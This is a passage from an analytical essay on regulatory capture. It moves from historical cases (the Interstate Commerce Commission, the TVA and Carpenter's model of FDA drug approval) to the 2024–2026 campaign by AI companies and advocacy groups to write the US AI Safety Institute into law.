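Wallach objects that the test is so demanding that probably no case satisfies it without controversy, and the airline example supports him. He adds that some of the book's own contributors don't apply it. Susan Webb Yackee, for example, infers capture at the Department of Transportation from business groups' heavy involvement and consistent influence, without saying what the public interest required. Wallach thinks people still use the word "capture" because it is useful in politics. Whoever calls an agency captured no longer has to show that its policy is bad, since anyone who defends the policy looks like a tool of the industry. He also points out that the older, looser theory, though careless scholarship, had some good results, because it helped bring about the deregulation of airlines, trucking and long-distance calls.

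His best example is a company that asked to be regulated. In the 2000s Philip Morris lobbied hard for the Food and Drug Administration to regulate tobacco, which Congress authorised in 2009. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another contributor, presents the outcome as a victory over industry influence. Wallach replies that one can easily tell the opposite story, in which the market leader wanted rules that would keep out upstarts. On Carpenter and Moss's test, the lobbying is the action, and a wish to exclude rivals would be the intent. These would not be enough to show capture if the law also served public health, and whether people think it did depends on the model of the public interest they start from.

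Engstrom takes this point about definitions further. Calling a policy captured requires knowing what an uncaptured agency would have chosen, and almost any policy can pass as the public-spirited one. He finds little solid evidence for capture of the ordinary, self-interested kind, since organised industries often lose. He thinks cultural capture is hard to distinguish from an industry winning an argument. He finds the distinction between weak and strong capture helpful because the two call for different remedies. Cary Coglianese makes a related case in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*. If an industry persuades a regulator to cut the cost of a new standard from tens of billions of dollars to a few billion, its firms are better off than under the first draft but still pay billions more than they would with no standard. The public may also be better off if the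 first draft cost far more than it was worth.

Posner suggests that "in the interest of clarity" scholars might retire the term "capture." When he and Stigler wrote in the 1970s, many agencies resembled cartels run by the state, but today's arguments are mostly about how strict a rule should be. Moss and Carpenter agree that regulation has changed in this way, but they keep the term because their definition is broader and covers firms that weaken rules as well as firms that exploit them.

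Carpenter and Moss respond to the complaint that their test is difficult to meet by arguing that a claim with one part missing can still be worth making, if the person making it says which part. They also recognise that citizens and ministers must act on inconclusive evidence. In a later essay for ProMarket, Carpenter proposed a firmer baseline for the public interest. He used the intent of statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld, and defined capture as the degree to which industry pressure pulls policy away from that intent. He conceded that there is no agreed way to measure this, and suggested that an executive order could set out criteria.

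Statutory intent is easier to argue about than the public interest in general, but it is a poor guide to what the public needed when an industry has shaped the statute. Carpenter and Moss's definition covers capture of the law itself, and Stigler's truck weight limits were statutes. Congress has not yet defined the US AI institute's purpose in law, so nobody can measure the institute against its statute until a bill such as Obernolte's passes. If one passes, what the companies asked for during drafting will be part of the evidence of whether the law was captured.

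## How railroads, the TVA and drug makers supported agencies that dealt with them

Political scientists have long considered it ordinary for an industry to support an agency that deals with it, though a critic may find this odd even if they can't show that the industry turned the agency away from the public interest. Railroads, farm organisations and drug makers each supported a federal agency that dealt with them, with very different results.

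### Why agencies look for supporters

Norton Long's essay "Power and Administration" (1949) is the classic statement of the constituency view. Long, an American political scientist, began with an agency that has a statute, presidential orders and the courts' approval but still can't get anything done. He argued that the agency lacks power, and he thought American political parties were too loosely organised to provide it from above. A president may lose interest in a programme, and the members of Congress who voted to create it may not vote to fund it. Officials therefore have to gather support themselves from committees, clients and other organised groups. Long thought a prudent administrator should watch that support as closely as the agency's accounts.

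Long's argument explains why companies often write to Congress on behalf of an agency, but it doesn't show that the public benefits. Durant (2015), in *Whither Power in Public Administration*, found that the essay's claims had a mixed record. Long had expected agencies' competition for power to make the federal government more coordinated, a claim Durant calls "problematic". Durant also finds that the system Long defended, in which each agency cultivates support from its own groups, produced a bias toward special interests that many citizens disliked.

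Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) is about agencies that gained support without becoming dependent on any one supporter. He calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they think best and politicians and organised interests accept it, even though they would have preferred something else. Of the three federal departments he compared between 1862 and 1928, the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture gained a good deal of autonomy, while the Interior Department mostly failed to. The two successful departments had a reputation for doing things nobody else could do, and their officials had ties to many groups that had little else in common.

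The Post Office, for example, started a parcel service in 1913 over the opposition of the private express companies, because farmers and reformers in both parties wanted it. Harvey Wiley, a chemist at the Agriculture Department, built a coalition of women's clubs, doctors, state chemists and some food manufacturers, including H. J. Heinz, to push for a national food and drug law. Congress passed the law in 1906, and Wiley's bureau later became the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Heinz had a commercial reason to help, since it was learning to make ketchup without the chemical preservative that its competitors used. But Heinz was one supporter among many, and the law could have passed without it.

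### Olney's advice to a railroad president

Richard Olney's letter of 28 December 1892 is probably the most quoted evidence that a company may want to keep its regulator. Olney, a prominent corporate lawyer who became US Attorney General a few months later, advised the railroad president Charles Perkins not to seek repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. The 1887 act had created the Interstate Commerce Commission to oversee the railroads.

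Olney argued that it was wiser to use the Commission than to destroy it. He said it satisfied the public demand for supervision, even though the courts had narrowed its functions and left that supervision "almost entirely nominal". He expected it to lean further toward "the business and railroad view of things" as it aged and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people", protecting the companies from hostile laws.

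Carpenter and Moss write that the letter helped inspire Marver Bernstein and Samuel Huntington, two founders of the academic theory of capture, and that a speaker recited it on the Senate floor. But they argue that it isn't direct evidence that the Commission ever sided with the railroads, because it contains only the prediction of one person who may have had an interest in the matter.

Olney's letter to Perkins is good evidence that at least one well-placed adviser thought a weak regulator was better for the railroads than none, because it would hold off a stronger law. This counts against the claim that companies would never support an overseer for that reason. The letter doesn't show that Perkins took the advice or that other railroads agreed. Olney was trying to talk Perkins out of repeal, so repeal must have had some appeal in the industry. The Commission's weakness in 1892 also came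 from the courts, and it can't be attributed to officials siding with the railroads.

Later events fit Olney's prediction only in part. The barrier he expected failed in 1906, when Congress gave the Commission power to set maximum railroad rates. In 1911 the Commission used its stronger powers to refuse general rate increases the railroads had requested. By the 1930s, however, it was also issuing the trucking licences that Stigler criticised, which limited the railroads' new competitors.

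Huntington explained the change in a 1952 article on the Commission's decline. In his account, farmers, merchants who shipped goods and progressive politicians supported the Commission in its early decades but drifted away after the First World War, and the railroads became its main defenders. The Commission then favoured the railroads in decisions on rates and on competition from trucks and barges. Huntington's account, which has its critics, doesn't require the railroads to have bribed or deceived anyone. The Commission's officials needed support, and the railroads were the only large group still offering it.

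### What the TVA gave up for local support

Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, in 1933 to build dams, control floods, sell electricity and produce fertiliser in a poor region of the South. Private power companies fought it in court for most of its first decade, so it needed allies. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied how it won them in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), which *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) lists as one of his two most-cited works.

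TVA leaders said that they worked through the valley's own institutions instead of imposing plans from Washington. Selznick saw something less democratic in this. He called it co-optation, by which he meant that an organisation brings outsiders into its leadership or policy-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence. He distinguished two forms:

- In formal co-optation, an organisation gives outsiders a visible role because it needs to look legitimate or needs their help in reaching the public. They share the responsibility for decisions, but they gain little power over them.
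- In informal co-optation, an organisation gives a powerful group a real say over policy because that group could do it serious harm. Neither side has any reason to advertise the arrangement.

The TVA's local farmers' associations were mainly an example of the formal kind. The TVA helped to organise them, and by 1949 they handled fertiliser in nearly all of the valley's 125 counties. Farmers ran the associations and took responsibility for them, but the main decisions about the programme were made elsewhere.

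The TVA's informal co-optation involved the state agricultural colleges, through which it ran its farm programme. The colleges' county advisers worked closely with the American Farm Bureau Federation, which lobbied for better-off farmers. Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee. According to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, he was reluctant to back programmes for tenants, small landowners and Black residents that would anger large landowners and white racists.

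The TVA got a good return. The Farm Bureau defended it in Congress, and its electricity programme, which mattered most to many of its leaders, survived. Selznick recorded what it gave up:

- TVA officials had first planned to buy a wide strip of land around the new reservoirs and keep it in public ownership. Under pressure from the agricultural side, they reduced these purchases.
- The TVA's agricultural staff opposed the work of two other federal agencies in the valley, the Soil Conservation Service and the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor farmers.
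- The farm programme mostly reached farmers who were already doing fairly well, and it left out the Black agricultural colleges.

Selznick found that the bargain changed the TVA from inside, and that its leaders gave up more than they had intended. The agricultural staff came to speak for the colleges in internal disputes, so decisions about forests and public land also shifted in the colleges' favour, although these had little to do with fertiliser.

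The TVA didn't regulate the Farm Bureau or the colleges, but Carpenter and Moss allow that groups other than a regulated industry can capture an agency. The TVA's reservoir land policy is the best candidate for capture, because the original policy gives a baseline, the policy later changed, and Selznick identified who pushed for the change. Capture of that policy wouldn't settle whether the public lost overall, since millions of people got cheap electricity partly because of the same alliance.

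*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the same history, puts more weight on conflict than Selznick did. It attributes the TVA's development to New Deal quarrels, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". Tenants and Black farmers went without help on either account, but if *Power Plays* is right, "co-optation" may be too gentle a word, because it suggests that the TVA's leaders chose a trade when some of them had lost a fight.

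### How a regulator can favour large drug makers without capture

Drug approval is the hardest of these cases to interpret. The FDA decides which products may be sold, and studies before 2004 found that firms with more employees and more applications got their drugs approved faster. That looks like capture on Stigler's reasoning. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, built a mathematical model to see whether the pattern could arise when no firm has political influence.

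The regulator in his model cares about its reputation for protecting the public. A good reputation brings an agency public support, more discretion from politicians, protection from attack and better staff. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation, and a recall doesn't repair it, because everyone can see that the approval was a mistake. The regulator therefore treats approval as irreversible. Delay also harms the regulator, because patients who want treatment complain to politicians.

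The regulator knows how well each drug works but must learn its danger, μ, from trials. The harm it observes by time t is

X(t) = μt + σz(t)

where z(t) is random noise and σ is the size of the noise. Before the trials, the regulator expects danger m, with variance s. After seeing total harm x by time t, it combines the two sources of information:

estimated danger = (m/s + x/σ²) ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

remaining uncertainty S(t) = 1 ÷ (1/s + t/σ²)

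Suppose the regulator expects a danger of 6 with a variance of 4, and σ² is 8. Over two periods it sees total harm of 8, or 4 per period. Its new estimate is (1.5 + 1) ÷ (0.25 + 0.25) = 5, halfway between the 6 it expected and the 4 it saw, and the variance falls to 2.

Approval brings the regulator a political payoff A, which is larger when more patients want the drug. If the regulator knew the danger exactly, it would approve any drug with μ below δA, where δ is the rate at which it discounts the future. Since it doesn't know, it sets a stricter limit:

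approval limit = δA − (S(t)² ÷ 2σ²) × F″

F″ describes how sharply the value of continuing the review curves as estimated danger changes. The full amount subtracted from δA is the value of waiting for more evidence. If δA is 5.5 and waiting is worth 1, the limit is 4.5. The drug in the example has an estimated danger of 5, which is below 5.5 but above 4.5, so the agency doesn't approve it yet. As evidence accumulates, S(t) shrinks and the limit rises toward δA.

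Large firms' first advantage is familiarity. Carpenter assumes that firms differ in how careful they are, so each adds its own amount of danger to all its products. The regulator's estimate of that amount has a variance of 1 for a firm it has never dealt with, and 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2, for a firm with four approved drugs and no others under review. With the numbers above, the variance at the start of a review is 5 for the newcomer's drug and 4.2 for the familiar firm's. After two periods, S(t) is about 2.22 for the newcomer and 2.05 for the familiar firm. Because the formula squares S(t), the deduction for waiting is about 15% smaller for the familiar firm if F″ is the same. Its drug therefore faces an easier limit and, on average, is approved sooner.

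This can happen even if the familiar firm has a poor safety record. A bad record raises the estimated danger at the start of the review, but familiarity raises the limit. Carpenter shows that familiarity can outweigh a moderately bad record when approval comes early. An outsider who saw a firm with a worse record get a faster decision would probably suspect corruption.

The second advantage goes to the first firm to offer a treatment for a disease. Carpenter assumes that patients who already have a treatment stop pressing the FDA for another. Suppose that 100,000 people have a disease and that every drug for it cures 40% of those who are still ill. The first drug would cure 40,000 people, the second 24,000 and the third 14,400. The benefit of approval falls with each drug, most sharply between the first and second, so each review tends to take longer than the one before. Even a better second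 drug that cured 50% would help only 30,000 of the remaining 60,000, so it could still wait longer than the first. Large firms can afford to enter new markets early, so they benefit most often.

Carpenter uses the history of AIDS drugs to defend the assumption about patients. Activists crowded into the FDA's headquarters to demand approval of one drug, ddI. To protest the price of another, AZT, they went to the New York Stock Exchange instead, and the manufacturer cut the price from $8,000 to $6,400.

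Slow review is a third advantage for large firms, because a company with twenty products can wait out a year's delay that may ruin a company with only one.

The FDA may still have been captured, but large firms' faster approvals can't settle the question. When Carpenter added a firm's political influence to the model, it increased the advantage of entering early, so innocent and corrupt causes may work together. The model also assumes a regulator with a perfect memory and takes the flow of new drugs as given, whereas in reality officials leave and firms decide what to submit.

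The model makes predictions that could distinguish the explanations. If familiarity explains larger firms' advantage, that advantage should shrink once researchers account for how many applications a firm has made before. The advantage of being first should depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture theory it should depend on how well producers are organised. Carpenter cites earlier studies that fit his account, including one that found quicker approvals for firms with more applications, but he was still working on the direct test of firm size when he published.

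Drug makers have more direct reasons to support the FDA. *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models whether approval rules affect what consumers believe about the products on sale. If people buy medicines more readily because they trust the FDA, every honest manufacturer gains from the FDA's strictness. Since 1992 companies have also paid fees that fund much of the FDA's drug review, and in return the agency has committed to deadlines for its decisions. Manufacturers have regularly supported renewing this arrangement. Faster decisions benefit companies and patients, but reviewers working to a deadline may be less careful.

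### Telling healthy support from capture

When a company supports an agency that deals with it, these cases suggest looking at who else supports the agency, what the agency gives in return, and whether it still decides against its supporters.

A broad coalition protects an agency because the agency can lose one member's support without endangering its survival. After the First World War, the Commission had few supporters besides the railroads, so a railroad complaint threatened its survival. The number of supporters is a poor measure of breadth. The TVA had associations all over the valley, but most relied on the same colleges and county advisers. Letters from ten AI companies that want the same thing would add little to a letter from one. Support from insurers, trade unions or independent scientists would add more, because they have different reasons to want the agency. Even a broad coalition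 can agree to put the burden on people outside it, as happened with the valley's tenant farmers.

What the agency gives in return matters because some favours are part of its job. An FDA reviewer who answers a manufacturer promptly also serves patients. When TVA officials gave up public land to keep the Farm Bureau's support, they dropped a policy they had thought was right, and people outside the bargain were worse off. It helps to ask whether officials would have made the same decision without the supporter, and whom it harmed. The FDA's deadlines fall in between, since patients may benefit from faster reviews but be harmed by hasty ones. A supporter may also benefit without the agency doing anything. In Olney's plan, the Commission's existence would help the railroads by keeping Congress from passing a stricter law.

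Decisions against supporters are the best of these signs, because a captured agency would find them hard to make. The Commission's refusal to raise railroad rates in 1911 is strong evidence that the railroads didn't control it then. Heinz would have gained from a ban on the preservative its rivals used, and Wiley wanted one too, but the Agriculture Department allowed small amounts after a panel of scientists found them harmless. Carpenter cites an official 1995 estimate that 40% to 50% of new drug applications to the FDA failed.

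An agency that refuses few products isn't necessarily soft, since companies may hold back those they expect it to refuse. But Carpenter's reasoning suggests that even a strict agency should keep refusing some. If firms submitted only good products, officials would have no reason to check them carefully, and firms would then start submitting bad ones. It is therefore hard to find an innocent explanation for a long record with no refusals. It also matters which requests the agency refuses, because it might reject a company's minor ones and grant all those that affect the company's profits.

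A body with no power to refuse anything can't build up such a record. It can still publish a test result that embarrasses a company that supports it, or report such a result to ministers. If the company then keeps sending its products for testing and asking the government to fund the body, its support probably doesn't depend on favourable results.

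## The campaign to keep the US institute, 2024 to 2026

In its first year, the US AI Safety Institute had no basis in statute. President Biden had created it through an executive order, which Donald Trump's 2024 campaign platform promised to repeal, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. AI companies, trade associations, universities and safety groups asked Congress to write the institute into law before Biden left office. Congress did not, and in June 2025 the new administration changed the institute's name and purpose. The companies' letters, the bills they endorsed and their proposals to the White House show what they wanted.

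### Two letters to Congress

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, organised the first letter. They sent it on 29 July 2024 to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, which handle legislation on NIST. More than 45 organisations signed it, as Gastfriend (2024) reported in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*.

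The signatories' case was mostly commercial. They argued that many businesses had held back from AI because they worried about the risks, and that voluntary standards would reassure them. They presented NIST's lack of regulatory authority as an advantage. They also told the committees that nobody was better placed than American innovators to say which guidelines were necessary and practical. A critic could fairly read this last claim as companies asking to help write their own tests, although several groups that campaign for stricter AI rules signed the same text.

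The bill's sponsors used the letter immediately. The Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider the bill that week, and the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* quoted the letter and reported that Democrat Ben Ray Luján and Republican Roger Wicker had joined as cosponsors. The institute had no natural public following, so it drew support from the organisations it dealt with, a method Norton Long would have recognised.

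The same two groups sent a second letter on 21 October, this time to the party leaders of both chambers. They asked for a final law before the end of the year, with money for the institute to do research and to test models before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute* gives the number of signatories as more than 60. The list has 66 names, which fall into these groups:

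| Type of signatory | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | 4 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI |
| Other companies | 31 | Including Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, Cohere, Intel, Palantir and Lockheed Martin |
| Trade associations | 7 | Including ITI, TechNet and the National Retail Federation |
| Investors | 2 | A.Capital, SV Angel |
| Open-model groups | 3 | Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Common Crawl Foundation |
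| Safety campaigners and researchers | 7 | Including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and FAR AI |
| Other non-profit groups | 8 | Including the Federation of American Scientists and Public Knowledge |
| Universities | 4 | Carnegie Mellon, Drexel, Capitol Technology University, and a research centre at Berkeley |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Amazon, Microsoft and Cohere also train general-purpose models, and counting them as frontier developers would raise that group to seven. Meta could belong with the open-model groups because it published the weights of its main models. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

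Companies, trade associations and investors make up 44 of the 66 signatories, or two-thirds. They are not all independent of one another, since Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub signed separately and the trade associations represent many of the same firms. The other 22 are harder to explain as a front for the industry. Earlier that year, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had backed state legislation that several of the corporate signatories opposed. Hugging Face and EleutherAI also signed, although they had the most to lose from any scheme to shut out open models.

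The institute therefore had a broader coalition than the Interstate Commerce Commission had after the First World War, when the railroads were nearly alone in defending it. But no trade union, insurer or civil rights organisation signed in October, and neither letter mentioned bias or discrimination, which the institute's critics on the left thought it should study.

### What the bills would have created

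The October signatories backed two bills that had already passed committee. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, had introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) in April. Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (H.R. 9497) in the House in September. A clause-by-clause comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), sets the House bill beside the version of the Senate bill that the committee approved. They differed as follows:

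| | Senate bill (S. 4178) | House bill (H.R. 9497) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Advancement and Reliability |
| Main work | Voluntary best practices for assessing AI, and shared testing facilities with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | Measurement science, evaluations of AI systems, and research to support voluntary standards |
| Specialist hires under a fast-track rule | Up to 30, until 2035 | Up to 15, until 2029 |
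| Money | No amount | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Information from companies | Exempt from public disclosure | No agency may use it to regulate the company that gave it |
| Expiry | Testing facilities end after seven years | The whole section ends after six years |

Neither bill gave the institute enforcement powers, and the House bill specified that nothing in it required private organisations to share data. The Senate bill went further on testing, with facilities that would look for AI systems able to carry out cyberattacks by themselves or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Companies could volunteer their models for testing. The original Senate bill also asked for guidelines that varied with company size.

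The House clause on company information is the part that most resembles a favour to industry. If a company gave the centre information, no federal, state, local or tribal agency could use it "to regulate the activity of such entity". For example, if a developer told the centre that an unreleased model had helped a tester with a difficult step in making a nerve agent, a state regulator who learned of this could not use that report to act against the developer. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group that had signed the July letter, called the clause "highly risky" for this reason.

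The clause also has a reasonable defence, because companies that share information voluntarily will share less if regulators can use it. Congress had put a similar limit in a 2015 law on reporting cyber threats. The House bill left existing reporting duties alone, so a regulator with its own power to demand the information could still do so. But the bill didn't make clear whether the information a company had shared included the centre's own test results, or only the model and documents the company handed over. If the results counted, the clause would have kept the government's best evidence on dangerous models away from every regulator.

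The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Scale AI among the endorsers. They supported a bill containing the clause, but did not necessarily write it. Carson's group and the Center for AI Policy, which wanted stricter AI rules, also endorsed the bill.

An amendment by Young to the Senate bill would have set up a tax-exempt foundation to take private donations in support of NIST. The Future of Life Institute wanted the bill to stop Congress from counting these donations when it set the US institute's budget, because counting them "may incentivize corporate capture". An office that relied on company gifts for part of its running costs would have found it harder to publish a test result that embarrassed a donor, a problem the drafters could have fixed with one sentence.

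### Why Congress passed neither

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, was the most prominent opponent of the Senate bill, which he regarded as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation. During the committee's debate he proposed replacing the bill's entire text with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI executive order and anything like it. No other senator supported him, according to Axios (2024), but the committee accepted other amendments of his, including one directing the President to stop federal agencies from promoting certain ideas, such as that developers should design AI to be equitable.

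Obernolte nevertheless told NOTUS that he was "highly confident" that at least part of the legislation would move, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, liked the idea of one expert body at NIST instead of every agency hiring its own specialists. Bill Foster, a Democrat on the House AI task force, was less optimistic. He said that his Republican colleagues would not sign anything that might spend money or look like regulation, and he thought a law without new funding would be "just noise". The $10 million in the House bill matched the institute's existing funding.

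Foster turned out to be closer to the truth. After the November elections, Senate Republicans abandoned talks on a package of AI bills, and Cruz, who was about to become the committee's chair, was among the few who kept the institute out of must-pass legislation. Axios (2024) had earlier found few AI provisions in the defence bill. The House bill got no further than its committee vote on 11 September, the last action listed in AIP's legislative tracker, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act*. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* records that the Senate bill reached the Senate's calendar on 18 December, too late for a vote. Young said nobody had offered a substantive objection to it.

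The defeat suggests that the companies had little influence over the bill, or chose to use little of it. Some of the richest companies in the world asked for an inexpensive, uncontroversial law with sponsors from both parties, and a handful of senators stopped it. Signing a joint letter is easy, so perhaps the companies did not care enough to call in political favours. That would fit Stigler's prediction that an industry puts little effort into a body that cannot keep out rivals.

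### The new name and mission

On 3 June 2025, Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The Commerce Department kept it at NIST and had it continue its work on model testing, security vulnerabilities and voluntary agreements with developers. MacKenzie reported that Carson took this as good news.

Serena Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, saw a larger change. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) contrasts the new remit with the old institute's aim of advancing the science of AI safety together with universities and civil society. The department dropped that aim and instead told the centre to serve as industry's contact, resist foreign regulation, compare American AI with foreign systems and "ensure US dominance of international AI standards".

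The institute's consortium, a group of more than 280 organisations that advises on standards, changed more slowly. It still had "AI Safety Institute" in its name when Oduro wrote. By February 2026 the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), one of its members, was calling it the NIST AI Consortium, and its name formally changed in May. Universities and civil society groups remained members, but Oduro doubted that they would have much influence.

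Some of Oduro's evidence shows that a shift from social harms to security was under way in two countries before Lutnick's announcement, so a change of American president cannot account for all of it. In November 2023, under Biden, NIST held its first workshop on the institute, and the plans included a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked organisers to build civil society's concerns, such as discrimination, into every working group. NIST did not, and the group on society and technology became one on safety and security. She also notes that when Britain renamed its institute in early 2025, its government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

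### What the companies asked for in 2025

In early 2025, before the institute was renamed, the White House invited the public to suggest policies for its AI Action Plan. The largest developers responded in March. Their submissions are better evidence of what each company wanted than a joint letter, because no company had to weaken its text to suit 65 others.

Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and build on its existing testing agreements with companies. It wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models, foreign or American, for national security threats, and it did not ask for relief from state law in return.

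OpenAI complained of the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures and proposed a voluntary partnership between developers and the federal government, possibly run by a remade AI Safety Institute. Participating companies would get a single point of entry to the government and protection from some legal liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. Google also asked for federal action to prevent a patchwork of state rules on frontier AI.

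OpenAI's proposal is the clearest case in this period of a company offering to accept a federal tester if the government removed a binding law. It closely follows the logic of Olney's advice to the railroads that a supervisor with few powers was worth keeping because it could hold off something stronger. Under OpenAI's plan, a company could escape state laws, which can carry fines, by cooperating with a federal office that had no power over it.

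The same argument can also be made on public-interest grounds. Fifty sets of rules on the most capable models could be costly and inconsistent, and federal testers with access to classified information may be better than any state agency at judging how much a model would help someone build a weapon. OpenAI also limited its request to rules on frontier model security, which would have left state laws on subjects such as privacy or hiring alone. But these are reasons to replace the state rules with a strong federal standard, and a voluntary partnership isn't one. OpenAI's proposal would have taken away the states' means of stopping a dangerous release without giving the federal government any.

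The White House did not accept the bargain. Its Action Plan of July 2025 gave the renamed centre new evaluations to carry out but did not exempt participants from state law. Congress didn't grant the exemption either. The Senate removed a moratorium on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill that July, and negotiators left preemption out of that year's defence bill even though Trump wanted it, as MeriTalk reported.

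Some companies pursued lighter regulation through Cruz, the senator who had blocked the institute's bill. In September 2025 he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for temporary waivers from federal rules, along with a broader framework that opposed a patchwork of state regulation. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, and six of them also signed the October 2024 letter: Meta, Microsoft, ITI, SIIA, TechNet and Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not on it. Meta and Microsoft wanted both a permanent federal tester and fewer binding rules. This is close to the pattern suggested earlier as real evidence of capture, in which a company lobbies for an institute's budget but against giving it powers. The match isn't exact, because the SANDBOX Act concerned other agencies' rules,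 not the institute's.

### The bills of 2026

Cantwell and Young, with Hickenlooper and Blackburn, reintroduced their bill as S. 3952 on 26 February 2026 (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*). It would authorise CAISI under its new name. Young had said in 2024 that he would be happy to rename the institute if that helped. The centre would work with industry on voluntary standards, benchmarks and transparency guidelines (Axios, *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill*, 2026).

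The list of supporters was much shorter than in 2024. The Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026) includes statements from SIIA, the Center for Data Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and SeedAI, but none from a frontier developer. The companies may have left the endorsement to SIIA, or Young's office may have published only some of the endorsements, so their absence does not show that they had lost interest. SIIA complained in its statement that the British institute had ten times the American centre's staff and funding. The bill was still in committee at the end of August, according to the bill-tracking site Modern Action.

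Obernolte's new bill, H.R. 9363, would call the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The committee's text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363*, reuses the section heading of his 2024 bill. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed amendments to provide $100 million a year and end the cap on specialist hires. He withdrew both because, Roll Call reported, nobody yet knew how much money or how many experts the centre needed. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chair, also favoured a larger sum.

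These figures are ceilings, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress must appropriate the money separately. A $100 million authorisation could still produce a $10 million budget. For fiscal 2026, Congress appropriated up to $10 million, the same amount the institute had two years earlier under its old name.

In early June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override many state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. The 269-page draft would also put CAISI into law. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

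Like OpenAI's 2025 proposal, the draft pairs preemption with the federal institute, but it would require much more of the companies. According to Cybersecurity Dive, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks and hire a licensed outside auditor to check their compliance. CAISI would certify the auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced the same month, would add mandatory incident reporting. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Obernolte's bill two years earlier had disclaimed any new regulatory authority.

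At the start of December 2026 the centre still had no statute. Obernolte hoped the House would pass one before Democrats take control on 3 January, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* ("US Republicans try to lock in weak AI regulation"), a 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. It describes a version with $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and might go ahead without Obernolte. Trahan's version would not benefit a company that hoped to replace state laws with a weaker federal scheme.

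### Entry-barrier capture

The campaign would count as entry-barrier capture if the companies had sought a rule that hinders their rivals, but the 2024 bills contained no such rule. If anything, small developers stood to gain, because published tests and security tools would have spared them the cost of building their own. Cohere, Clarifai and Hugging Face, which all compete with larger firms in some way, endorsed the plan.

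Voluntary standards could still become a barrier to competitors later. If government buyers refused models that had not passed an institute test, or a future law copied the standards, the firms that helped write them would have a head start. This risk makes the July letter's remark about American innovators more relevant. But the consortium was open to universities, open-source groups and small firms, so the largest developers could not write the standards alone, and nobody has pointed to a standard that the institute wrote to favour them.

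The 2026 draft does impose compulsory costs, but on the largest companies. A developer with $20 million in revenue would not need an auditor until it grew past $500 million, by which point it could afford an audit. The certification of auditors deserves closer attention, since it would be the institute's first real power over who may do business. A developer couldn't use certification to exclude a rival directly, but it might press the institute to certify lenient auditors, which would be corrosive capture.

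### Corrosive capture and the change of administration

Corrosive capture fits the record better, though the elements that Carpenter and Moss's test requires come from different events. OpenAI's submission shows industry action and at least some of the intent, but the government never granted the exemption OpenAI wanted. The institute's June 2025 mission counts as a shift away from the public interest, at least for anyone who thinks the public needed an institute that studied discrimination or worked closely with civil society, but there is little sign that companies caused that shift.

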